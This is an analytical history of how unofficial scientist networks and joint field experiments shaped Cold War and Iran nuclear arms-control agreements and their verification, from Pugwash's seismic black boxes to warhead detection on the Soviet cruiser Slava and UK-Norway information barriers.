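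*Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) reports that Doty led the American side from 1962 until the project ended in 1975. Bernd Kubbig, a German political scientist, regards Pugwash as historically important but limited as a working forum. In his account, the scientists needed smaller and more effective forms of cooperation before their expertise could affect policy much. This fits Dyson's report of what people thought of the two English conferences.

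### The sealed boxes of 1962

By 1962, the test ban negotiations had been stuck for some time on inspections. In May 1961, the United States wanted 12 inspections a year in the Soviet Union if seismologists located up to 60 events of magnitude 4.75 or more there. The quota would rise by one for every five further events, up to a maximum of 20 (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966). In June, Khrushchev told President Kennedy in Vienna that more than three inspections a year would amount to espionage.

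Three American and three Soviet scientists at the 1962 Pugwash conference proposed a way around this. Their plan was a large system of automatic seismic stations in sealed boxes, soon known as "black boxes". An international authority would check the boxes periodically and analyse the records. According to FAS (1962), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the aim was to provide enough seismic data that an international control commission would need to request very few on-site inspections.

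The boxes might have helped by reducing the number of suspicious events. Suppose there are 60 such events in a year and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, 12 inspections give them a 20% chance of visiting the right one, and three give them 5%. If better seismic data reduced the number of suspicious events to 15, three inspections would also give them a 20% chance. Real inspectors would do better than this because they would start with the most suspicious events. The boxes could therefore narrow the gap between the American and Soviet numbers, provided they worked and nobody could tamper with them.

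A US panel had already proposed unmanned stations in 1959, and in August 1961 the American negotiator offered to drop the magnitude threshold from the treaty if Moscow would accept more inspections or more control posts, manned or unmanned. The new element in the 1962 Pugwash statement was the signatures of three Soviet scientists.

The proposal then moved quickly, and its progress is well documented. By November, FAS had noticed repeated signs of official Soviet interest. On 22 November, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan answered a question in the House of Commons about the boxes and attributed them to the six scientists. He said they might reduce the number of unidentified events but would not remove the need for verification (Hansard, 1962). Within a month, the Soviet government had offered to put three boxes on its territory and give international personnel access to them. A British minister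 replied that well-placed boxes could help to detect events and, to some degree, identify them, but that some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, 19 December).

Within about three months, an unofficial statement had become part of an official Soviet position, and a British prime minister had named its source. This is strong evidence that the idea passed from the unofficial talks into government policy, but it doesn't show who started it. Moscow may have approved the idea beforehand and used its scientists to find out how the Americans would react. In the same three months, the Soviet government reduced the large network to three boxes, or about one for every 7 million square kilometres of the country. The scientists had meant the boxes to produce enough data to replace most inspections, and three could hardly do that.

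### Three inspections or seven

Khrushchev also returned to his old figure of three inspections. Officially, the Soviet Union had rejected international controls altogether since November 1961, so this was a real concession. The American numbers came down too:

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 1961 | 12 to 20 a year | 3 a year |
| January 1963 | 8 or more a year | 3 a year |
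| Later in early 1963 | 7 a year | 3 a year |

Contemporary reports differ on the January figure. FAS put the lower end of the American quota at eight, while The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* gave 10 to 12, later reduced to 10 and then seven. The article also reported that the United States had held its position since 1959, which conflicts with the American quota of 12 to 20 in 1961.

Each side believed it had already conceded more than the other, possibly because of informal conversations. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections. He said that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister in October that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied on 28 December that Dean said he had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. According to some later accounts, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner,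 had also suggested to Fedorov, the head of the Soviet experts in 1958, that Moscow propose a low number so that the two sides could bargain towards the middle.

The letters show that the two leaders gave different versions of the October conversation, but not what Dean said. Khrushchev had reason to exaggerate an American concession, and Dean had reason to deny making one without instructions. Khrushchev later told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections, believing this would bring a treaty, and that the Americans had then made him look foolish. His account may be true, but he was explaining the failure of his own offer.

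If there was an honest misunderstanding, it shows a serious weakness of informal signals. People use them because nobody has to stand by what they say, so there is no agreed record to consult when memories differ. But Dean was an official speaking to another official, so the episode was not simply a failure of second-track dialogue. Even a better record might not have saved the treaty, because the governments had yet to settle how inspections would work, including how large an area a team could search, and the US Senate would have had to approve any agreement.

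### A treaty without boxes or inspectors

Governments avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In September 1961, Kennedy and Macmillan had offered a ban on atmospheric tests with no international controls, which Khrushchev refused. As Jacobson and Stein point out, the West had never before accepted that national detection systems were enough. In November the Soviet Union proposed a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, also with national monitoring, but tied it to a halt in underground tests, and the West refused. In August 1962, the month of the Cambridge conference, the Western governments put forward two draft treaties, one for a total ban with international verification and one for a partial ban without it.

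In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text that month. The three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The treaty allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris spreads beyond the borders of the country that conducts them. It has no control organisation, inspections or black boxes. The parties relied on their own instruments, which could detect large explosions above ground from far away and pick up debris in the air. In the preamble they said they still wanted to end all tests.

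British Pugwash (2025) credits the 1962 meeting with developing the black box and says that this influenced the signing of the treaty, which it dates to October 1963, the month the treaty came into force. The treaty's text gives little support to the claim of influence, because the scientists had proposed the black box as a way to verify a ban on underground tests, and the treaty did not ban them. The formula that governments adopted had been in their own official offers for almost a year before the conferences in England.

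A more generous case for Pugwash is that years of contact made each side more willing to reach any agreement at all. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) made a fairly strong case that the conferences influenced international politics, and noted that historians particularly associate them with the 1963 treaty. But Rubinson also explains that this influence is very difficult to judge because the meetings were private, the organisation was complicated and it kept no institutional archive. The documents show that Pugwash clearly influenced the Soviet bargaining position on the test ban in late 1962, but nobody has shown that this influence affected the treaty itself.

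### How an argument against missile defence reached Moscow

The ABM Treaty is the stronger case, because the experts' argument matches what governments agreed. A missile defence uses interceptors to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. American scientists thought such defences dangerous in two ways, even though interceptors do not destroy cities.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and each builds a defence that can stop 200. The defence hardly matters against a full attack, because 800 warheads get through. But if one country strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's warheads on the ground, its defence can stop all 200 that remain for retaliation. Each country would therefore have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Either could also cancel the other's defence by building 200 more warheads, which might well be cheaper than the interceptors, and the arms race would continue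 with larger arsenals.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces this way of thinking to a network of American experts whose several factions agreed on enough to work together. Many had advised the US government. Wiesner, for example, was staff director of an official study in 1957 and later wrote that it convinced him that nobody could really protect the American population in a nuclear war. Adler emphasizes what happened inside the United States, where experts developed the theory and the government chose it as its basis for negotiation before it spread to the Soviet Union.

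In January 1964 two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued against missile defence in a paper for the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The American scientists who took up the subject that year also proposed a treaty. Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), says two Soviet scientists helped to persuade their government: Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

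Millionshchikov had been deeply sceptical at Udaipur, but by the end of 1964, after several informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic. This is the best evidence that unofficial contact changed anyone's mind, but it comes mainly from two American scientists who met him before and after, and other accounts of his views differ. The American argument did not persuade everyone who heard it. His colleague Nikolai Talensky, a retired general who had also attended Pugwash meetings, published an article defending missile defences in 1964.

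The scientists' argument had not persuaded the Soviet leadership by 1967 either. That June, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, met President Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made much the same case the scientists had made three years earlier. Kosygin rejected it with some anger. He thought it immoral to object to a system that protected people while building more weapons to kill them.

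A year later, the Soviet government said it was ready to discuss limits on both missile defences and offensive missiles. Formal talks began in November 1969, and the two countries signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972.

### Why the Soviet government changed its mind

In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista makes the main case that the scientists were responsible. He shows that Soviet participants in Pugwash had personal and institutional connections with Kosygin, the party leader Leonid Brezhnev and the officials who handled arms control. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them. Their disagreement came to the leaders' attention. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the joint study group that December. Afterwards, the Soviet government used the scientists' argument that missile defences would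 destabilise the nuclear balance, both in public and in private talks with the Americans.

The weak point in Evangelista's argument is the link between the scientists and the leaders. There is very little direct evidence of what Artsimovich or Millionshchikov told Brezhnev or Kosygin, or when. Soviet policy-making was secret, so the lack of evidence does not rule out such conversations, but Evangelista has to rely on timing and on the scientists' opportunities to speak to the leaders.

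Soviet leaders had other ways to learn the argument and other reasons to accept a treaty. McNamara had explained the argument to Kosygin in person, and American officials continued to make it during the negotiations. The Soviet government may also have borrowed American language to make negotiation easier. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control success to improve relations with Washington, and Soviet missile defences were not working well. If every technical adviser had given up on the technology, the leaders could have traded it away and lost almost nothing, whatever they thought about stability.

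The last objection is the strongest, and the record does not show whether it is right. If some Soviet advisers still thought good defences were within reach, a wish for better relations was probably not enough to make leaders give them up, and the scientists' argument may have been decisive. If hardly anyone thought so, the treaty would probably have happened without Pugwash. The two possibilities seem about equally likely.

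Kubbig is more confident, crediting Pugwash and the Doty group with radically changing the Soviet leadership's position and bringing Moscow to an American approach to arms control that had been alien to it. He attributes their success to raising an important subject at the right moment, maintaining lasting networks and looking for common interests. He also warns that the discussions were never purely scientific. Disagreements about whether the technology was desirable and how the two countries wanted to live with each other underlay the calculations, so a physicist's change of mind about missile defence was partly political.

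Adler's and Evangelista's accounts are partly compatible, since Adler mainly explains why Washington wanted such a treaty and Evangelista why Moscow accepted it. But Adler's account limits what we can credit to the meetings. American scientists already had the idea when they came to Pugwash, and they spent several years trying to persuade their Soviet colleagues. In terms of the two theories of unofficial talks described earlier, Pugwash helped spread an existing policy option, and there is little sign that it produced a new one.

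The trust explanation is somewhat better supported, though only among the scientists. Soviet participants would have been more likely to believe that missile defence was bad for their own country if they heard it from Americans they had known for years than if they read it in an American journal, where the writer was thinking about American security. A few Soviet citizens reached similar conclusions on their own or from American publications, but they seem to have been unusually independent thinkers. There is no evidence that this trust spread to the two governments, or that either used Pugwash to exchange information about its missile defence plans.

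In September 1972, four months after the signing of the ABM Treaty, Millionshchikov drafted a memorandum for the leadership of the Soviet Academy on 15 years of the Pugwash conferences. He listed six agreements that he believed had resulted from Pugwash proposals, among them the ABM Treaty, the 1963 test ban and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The memorandum is rare evidence from the time, but he was assessing his own work for the institution behind the Soviet delegation. Crediting Pugwash with six major treaties in 15 years also seems too generous, given how little the black boxes contributed to the test ban.

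The two sides exchanged roles after President Reagan announced a programme in 1983 to build missile defences in space. Soviet physicists under Yevgeny Velikhov set out to persuade Washington that this was a mistake, with American scientists as go-betweens. Von Hippel, who took part, judged that the Soviet group had a negligible direct effect on the American debate but more effect at home, where it helped to persuade Mikhail Gorbachev not to build a competing system. A similar argument, passed through a similar network, had little effect on a government committed to missile defence. In both periods, the scientists who seem to have mattered had access to their own leaders at a time when those leaders had other reasons to listen.

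### What the ABM Treaty let each side check

The ABM Treaty originally allowed each country two missile defence sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The parties agreed to verify these limits by national technical means, which in practice meant mainly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its activities in ways that impeded verification. They set up a joint commission to discuss suspicious activities.

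This worked without inspectors because a missile defence of that period needed very large radars, which took years to build and were hard to hide. A satellite that missed one on its first pass could therefore find it later. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied a violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The monitoring worked well, but the joint commission was slow to achieve anything.

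If Pugwash contributed to the ABM Treaty, it did so by helping to make the case for limiting missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites to check compliance. A second-track dialogue can therefore help to produce a verifiable commitment without doing much work on verification, if governments already have the right instruments. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

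### Unofficial talks with Iran

The July 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries can be compared more closely with what outside experts had proposed, because they published their proposals in detail. From about 2002, a group of former American diplomats and specialists met privately with Iranian academics and policy advisers. Three of the Americans, William Luers, Thomas Pickering and Jim Walsh, published a proposal in *The New York Review of Books* in 2008. Under this proposal, Iran could enrich uranium on its own soil, but several countries would jointly manage and operate the plant.

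The 2015 deal let Iran enrich uranium up to 3.67% in limited quantities, but it did not put the plants under multinational management, the distinctive part of the proposal. Iran's government had demanded the right to enrich for years, so the deal's acceptance of enrichment is weak evidence that the unofficial talks had any influence. American and Iranian officials had also begun secret talks, hosted by Oman, before the main negotiations made progress. The unofficial talks may have helped some Americans accept that Iran would not give up enrichment, but there is no way to tell from the text of the deal.

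### Redesigning the Arak reactor

Iran was building a 40-megawatt (thermal) reactor near the town of Arak. It would run on natural uranium and use heavy water to slow the neutrons. Such reactors are good at making plutonium for weapons, and this one could have made about 9 kilograms a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that a country could make a bomb from about 8 kilograms. Western governments wanted Iran to scrap the reactor or replace it with a different type, and Iran refused.

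In April 2014 four researchers at Princeton University, Ali Ahmad, Frank von Hippel, Alexander Glaser and Zia Mian, published a compromise in the magazine *Arms Control Today*. Iran would keep a heavy-water reactor but change its fuel and lower its power. The deal signed 15 months later did the same:

| | Original design | Princeton proposal, 2014 | Nuclear deal, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal power | 40 megawatts | 10 to 20 megawatts | At most 20 megawatts |
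| Fuel | Natural uranium | Low-enriched uranium | Uranium enriched to at most 3.67% |
| Plutonium a year | About 9 kg | Less than 1 kg | About 1 kg or less |

The reduction can be estimated from the reactor's fuel and power. Plutonium forms when uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons, while the chain reaction in fresh fuel depends on the rarer uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, so it has about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment, the ratio falls to about 26. For the same power, the new fuel should produce roughly a fifth as much plutonium (26 ÷ 138 ≈ 0.19). Halving the power cuts this to about a tenth of the original, or 0.9 kilograms a year. The estimate leaves out some important effects, including the fission of some of the plutonium inside the reactor, but it gives the right scale. At that rate, Iran would have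 needed more than eight years to accumulate the IAEA's 8 kilograms, compared with less than one year under the original design.

The Princeton proposal may not have influenced the deal, despite the striking resemblance between them. Norwegian researchers had already suggested changing the fuel in a 2012 study of how to convert the reactor, published in *Science & Global Security*, a journal that grew out of the contacts between von Hippel and Soviet scientists in the 1980s. In February 2014, two months before the Princeton article, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said publicly that Iran could change the design to produce less plutonium. Government laboratories also had their own reactor physicists. Anyone who wanted to keep the reactor and cut its plutonium output would soon have arrived at enriched fuel and lower power, because there are few other ways to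 do it.

The idea could plausibly have reached Tehran through Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator who worked in the same Princeton programme and knew people there. An independent publication could also have helped officials on both sides defend the compromise at home, because neither government had to present it as the other's demand. Influence was therefore possible, but the public record on Arak shows only that the Princeton proposal came before the agreement, and the Norwegians share the credit for proposing the idea early.

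### What inspectors could check, and what became of the deal

The negotiators made the commitments on Arak easy to observe. Iran had to remove the reactor's core vessel and fill it with concrete so that nobody could use it again. Iran promised to send the redesigned reactor's spent fuel abroad for the reactor's lifetime. It also agreed not to separate plutonium from spent fuel for 15 years, and without separation, the plutonium the reactor produced would be of little use for a bomb.

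IAEA inspectors had regular access to Iran's declared sites and continuously monitored some of its equipment. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit places that a country has not declared. If Iran objected to a request, a procedure with fixed deadlines was to settle the matter within 24 days. Critics pointed out that this is a long time when the evidence is a few documents or a small piece of equipment. The delay matters much less for a reactor, which nobody could move in that time.

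In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed the Arak reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete. The Arak provisions therefore met every test from proposal to verified commitment, whoever deserves the credit for the idea. Even so, the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The redesigned reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed it in June 2025. Three months later the United Nations sanctions that the deal had lifted came back into force, over the objections of Iran, Russia and China.

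## Joint field experiments that tested verification

Frank von Hippel, one of the four researchers behind the Princeton proposal for Arak, had helped to arrange earlier field experiments. Between 1986 and 1989, American and Soviet scientists recorded ground motion near nuclear test sites and measured the radiation from a real warhead. A trial can show whether a detector picks up a warhead through a steel tube as calculations predict, and whether the host country's navy will allow a foreigner to use the detector there.

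### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, giving verification as its main public reason. Von Hippel recounts that three Western groups had plans for monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union, two of which needed the American government's help. The third plan came from Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental campaign group. The Soviet foreign ministry rejected it, so Cochran approached the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose vice-president, Yevgeny Velikhov, was close to Gorbachev. The NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement on 28 May 1986, and less than two months later American seismologists were recording about 100 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, near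 Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the project's purpose as demonstrating that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The first year would cost NRDC about $2.4 million. Americans and Soviets ran the three stations together, at first with seismometers on the surface. They planned to add high-frequency instruments in boreholes about 90 metres deep, which NRDC expected to detect explosions as small as a few tons on the test site.

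The stations could also help with a dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. The American formula for converting magnitude into yield was based on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock in the upper mantle absorbs much of the seismic wave. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965. If waves travelled as well under Kazakhstan as under Alaska, it would have given more than 560 kilotons for a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons.

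For years, American officials nevertheless described Soviet violations as "likely." Even with the best available correction, a few Soviet tests seem to exceed the limit, but van der Vink and Paine found no more scatter than one would expect if all the tests were legal. Paine worked for NRDC and wanted a test ban, so he had an interest in that result.

Western seismologists monitored Soviet tests from distant stations, including some in Norway. Before 1986, however, all their own recordings from within the wider region came from Iran, Afghanistan and India, where the waves arrived after crossing geologically active country. The new stations let them measure the background noise near the test site and how quickly waves faded in the local rock. In September 1987 the team set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons next to the site, with three US congressmen and several reporters watching.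 The scientists repeated the demonstration with Soviet participation in Nevada in April 1988, using three 10-ton explosions.

### What the hosts would not allow

*Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history of the joint Soviet-American test-monitoring project, reports that the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons both opposed monitoring agreements with the United States. The Americans could choose places for their stations near the Soviet test site but could not enter it. In November 1986, three Soviet seismologists came to choose station sites around the Nevada test range, but the US government would not let them into the state, so they had to choose the sites without seeing them. NRDC reported that Washington would grant access only if the visitors also watched a nuclear test and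 a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American on-site method for measuring yields.

The most damaging restriction came when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987. Soviet officials told the Americans to turn off their instruments for at least three days, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. They did the same before each of the next tests that year. The stations therefore recorded background noise, earthquakes and chemical explosions, but not the Soviet nuclear tests of those months.

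Inspectors could not verify a treaty that limits the size of tests if they had to shut down their equipment during tests, since they would miss the only events they needed to measure. Shutdowns would matter much less under a total ban, because the order itself would suggest that a test was coming. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon*, NRDC attorney Jacob Scherr predicted the fourth test of the year from the latest shutdown order.

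Nobody in Kazakhstan tried to muffle an explosion either. The two governments had each tested that separately by exploding a nuclear device in an underground cavity. Amramina and Pilipenko report that in the American test, in Mississippi in 1966, the cavity weakened low-frequency waves by a factor of about 60, compared with a theoretical prediction of about 200. In a Soviet test of about 8 kilotons in 1976, the reduction was by a factor of about 30. The American cavity muffled high frequencies less than low ones, which supports NRDC's choice of high-frequency instruments. But the reductions in both tests were still large, and successfully recording an announced chemical explosion is little evidence that the instruments could detect a muffled nuclear one.

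### The governments' own experiment

In 1987 specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats with the verification rules that were holding up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. They settled on an experiment. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, each country would set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while both measured the yield there. The explosions took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

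CORRTEX uses an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface measure how fast the cable shortens. A more powerful explosion crushes it faster. The method avoids the uncertainty about how well distant rock carries seismic waves, but inspectors have to be at the test site before the explosion, and they need a suitable hole and good information about the surrounding rock.

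In this experiment, scientists from each side entered the other's test site and measured a nuclear explosion, which the NRDC's private team could not do even from 100 kilometres away. The experiment went further because both governments had asked for it and agreed in advance what they wanted from it.

Official sponsorship also let Washington promote its preferred method, CORRTEX. On the day of the second explosion, before anyone could have analysed the new data properly, the administration claimed in a statement that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988). Many American seismologists preferred seismic methods, partly because they thought CORRTEX was ineffective below about 75 kilotons. A method that works only for large explosions can verify a 150-kiloton limit but not a total ban, which the administration opposed.

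The experiment led to a binding commitment. The two sides agreed on a verification protocol, the US Senate unanimously approved ratification in September 1990, and the treaty entered into force that year. The James Martin Center's *Lab-to-Lab* credits the experiment with making the protocol possible. The treaty became verifiable but required little change in what either country did. Both had said since 1976 that they were observing the limit, and together they had carried out roughly 500 underground tests in the 14 years before ratification.

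Amramina and Pilipenko credit the NRDC project with encouraging later joint experiments, including this one. The dates only partly support this. President Reagan had invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed its agreement, so the US government was already willing to take part. The Soviet government became willing afterwards. The private stations may have made it easier for Moscow to admit American officials, but Gorbachev wanted arms control agreements anyway.

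### A warhead on the *Slava*

On the flight home from the Nevada demonstration in April 1988, Cochran and Velikhov discussed what to do next. American and Soviet negotiators were then arguing over long-range cruise missiles launched from ships. These missiles are small, and their nuclear and conventional versions often look identical. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any of its ships carried nuclear weapons, and it opposed Soviet inspections. The two governments had agreed in December 1987 to carry out experiments on the problem, but they had not done any.

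NRDC and the Soviet Academy did it themselves on 5 July 1989, off Yalta in the Black Sea. The Soviet navy provided the cruiser *Slava* with one nuclear-armed missile aboard, in a known launch tube. The director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, Yuli Khariton, had objected strenuously, and Gorbachev overruled him. That story reached Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, through von Hippel, who had it from Khariton. Scientists used seven instruments. The American germanium detector and the Soviet helicopters produced the important results, and two truck-mounted Soviet systems failed to find the warhead:

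| Instrument | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium detector (gamma rays) | On the launch tube, about 70 cm from the centre of the warhead | Identified uranium and plutonium |
| Soviet helicopter detectors (neutrons) | About 30 m and 76–80 m from the ship | Located the warhead on both passes |
| Soviet detector on a truck (gamma rays) | On a vessel alongside | Detected the ship but not the warhead |
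| Soviet "telescope" on a truck (gamma rays) | On shore | Did not detect the warhead |

A germanium detector measures the energy of each gamma ray it absorbs. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 emit gamma rays at different sets of energies, so each produces a recognisable pattern of peaks. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports about 393 counts a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck roughly 30 metres away.

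The simplest way to search a ship would be to look for places with unusually high counts. This would have found the warhead only from within about 2 to 5 metres, because steel is slightly radioactive and the background varied by about a factor of two along the ship. A bigger detector would not have extended that range, but a perfectly even background would have extended it to 13 to 20 metres. The uranium and plutonium peaks were more convincing evidence, because hardly anything else on a ship produces them, but above the launch tube they could be detected only to about 4 or 5 metres. At 4 metres, the detector receives about a thirtieth of the radiation it would at 73 centimetres ((4 ÷ 0.73)² ≈ 30).

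Neutrons could be detected at a longer range. Plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons plutonium, emits them spontaneously, and there are few natural neutrons to confuse with them. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones and required a signal three standard deviations above the background. At 30 metres the warhead's zone gave 6.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it gave 2.9, just above the threshold of 2.7. If the signal had fallen with the square of the distance, it should have been about 1.1. The detection at 76 metres may therefore have been partly luck, and this flight is not enough evidence for the range of 100 to 150 metres that the designers claimed.

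The Soviet navy had already used these helicopters to inspect American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979. In February 1988, however, a group of Soviet scientists working with von Hippel found no technical basis for Gorbachev's claim that the country could detect nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them. Von Hippel reasonably cites this as a sign of their independence, but they either did not know about the helicopters or did not think such a short-range system justified the claim. Independent experts can contradict their leader and still lack the secret information needed to judge whether he is right.

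### How to hide the warhead

The test was easy because the launcher stood in the open above the deck, it had no special shielding, and the scientists knew which tube to measure. Belyaev and colleagues said they had not considered concealment.

The Soviet navy would have had to weaken the warhead's most penetrating gamma ray about a hundredfold to hide it from detectors outside the tube. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues calculated that a thick layer of tungsten could do this, and the tube had about 12 centimetres of free space above the missile. Inspectors might then find no uranium or plutonium peaks from a tube that contained both. To check for shielding, they could look inside the tube, or put a gamma-ray source on one side and measure how much radiation reached the other. *Detecting nuclear warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) also describes using high-energy X-rays to reveal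 either the dense core of a warhead or the shielding around it.

Each of these answers requires giving inspectors more access. They would have to search the inside of a tube instead of placing a detector outside it, and then perhaps search the rest of the ship, because a crew might move a warhead to a shielded box during the inspection. The American and Soviet scientists agreed afterwards that passive detectors would have difficulty detecting warheads that were shielded, near reactors or without the isotopes that produce the strongest signals.

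This matters most for a ban, since inspectors would have to show that a ship carried no nuclear weapons. On the *Slava*, the detector found a warhead everyone knew was there. Finding nothing in a tube that might contain tungsten would be much weaker evidence that the tube held no warhead.

The experiment still serves as a precedent for harder problems. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) cited the test, in which helicopters could barely detect a warhead from 76 metres, when discussing how anyone could prove that a satellite 1,200 miles up contained one.

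### What the radiation gave away

The Soviet hosts limited the American measurement to ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over the scientists to enforce the limit. Cochran admits that he and Steve Fetter, a physicist on the team, added a few "setup and calibration" periods and collected about 24 minutes of data above the warhead. They wanted better statistics and the trick was harmless, but it shows why a host may not want to rely on visitors' promises about what they will record.

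Even this short measurement showed that the Soviet Union must have used uranium from reprocessed reactor fuel to make its weapons, because one peak came from a decay product of uranium-232, an isotope that forms in reactors. But Fetter, Cochran and colleagues found that many different models of the warhead's design fitted their data, with anything from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium. They concluded that measurements of less than an hour, from a few positions, would not reveal sensitive details.

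Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this, and work at an American laboratory gave them some grounds for concern. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore searched their own library of warhead designs for the best matches to the *Slava* data. Cochran heard that they identified a two-stage weapon using highly enriched uranium. He thought this was harmless, and he may have been right. But the NRDC team had tested what physicists could learn from the spectrum alone, and a rival nuclear power could also compare it with decades of its own secret designs.

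### A device that answers only yes or no

An information barrier is a device meant to solve this problem. It measures something secret and shows only an answer that the two sides have agreed on, such as yes or no. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues had suggested a simple precursor, a detector that would record only a few narrow ranges of energy.

Britain and Norway began working on a full joint verification experiment in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) describes the project as the first collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state on verifying the dismantlement of warheads. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors see a warhead's design, however much it trusted them.

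With a typical information barrier, an inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a question, for example whether an object contains plutonium with the mix of isotopes used in weapons.
2. The host brings in a closed container that is supposed to hold a warhead.
3. A gamma-ray detector records the full spectrum and sends it to a processor inside a sealed box.
4. The processor compares a few peaks with limits that both sides have approved.
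5. The box shows a green light for yes or a red one for no, and erases the spectrum.
6. The inspectors seal the container, so that they can tell whether anyone opens it before dismantlement.

On the *Slava*, such a device would have confirmed the presence of plutonium without revealing the rest of the spectrum to Livermore. The two sides also have to agree on the questions beforehand. If inspectors could keep changing the mass limit and asking again, each yes-or-no answer could halve the range of possible masses, and ten answers could narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

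The harder problem is that both sides have to trust the same measuring device. The host worries that hidden parts could record or transmit the secret spectrum, while the inspectors worry that a hidden switch could turn the light green whatever is in the container. If either side builds the device alone, the other has reason to reject it. And once the device has measured a real warhead, the host will not let the inspectors take it home to examine.

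One remedy is to build many identical boxes and choose among them at random. Suppose the host supplies ten, and the inspectors use one for the measurement and take apart three of the others. If any tampering would be visible, the host's best strategy is to rig two boxes. It then has about a 13% chance of having a rigged box used without the inspectors finding the other, while the inspectors have a 53% chance of finding a rigged one. The weak assumption is that they would recognise tampering, because someone could hide a change deep inside a computer chip.

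Britain and Norway designed the device jointly. They also exchanged roles in exercises in December 2008 and June 2009, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the non-nuclear inspector. In the June exercise, they field-tested two prototypes for the first time at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). The exercises also covered managed access, the rules for escorting inspectors and concealing things they must not see. By 2015 the partners had made confidence in the verification process a separate area of research.

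The warhead in these trials was notional. Norway had no design secrets to lose, and neither side was a real adversary trying to tamper with the information barrier. Exercises can be more realistic when the partner is an ally that may see secrets. Britain and the United States can exchange classified weapons data under a 1958 agreement, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) says that this let them investigate highly sensitive questions in depth. But working with such an ally also removes part of the problem that a barrier has to solve. Russia and the United States, which do have such secrets to protect from each other, worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on verifying weapons material between 1996 and 2002, but they never put a system into use.

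A green light also doesn't prove that the object is a warhead. A host could put weapons plutonium in a container and keep the real weapon elsewhere. Specialists call this the initialisation problem, and Norway's defence research institute, FFI (2010), lists it among the obstacles to a mutually acceptable system. Inspectors can reduce the risk by choosing weapons at missile bases, where a country is unlikely to deploy fakes, and following them under seal to the dismantlement site. This requires access to the bases.

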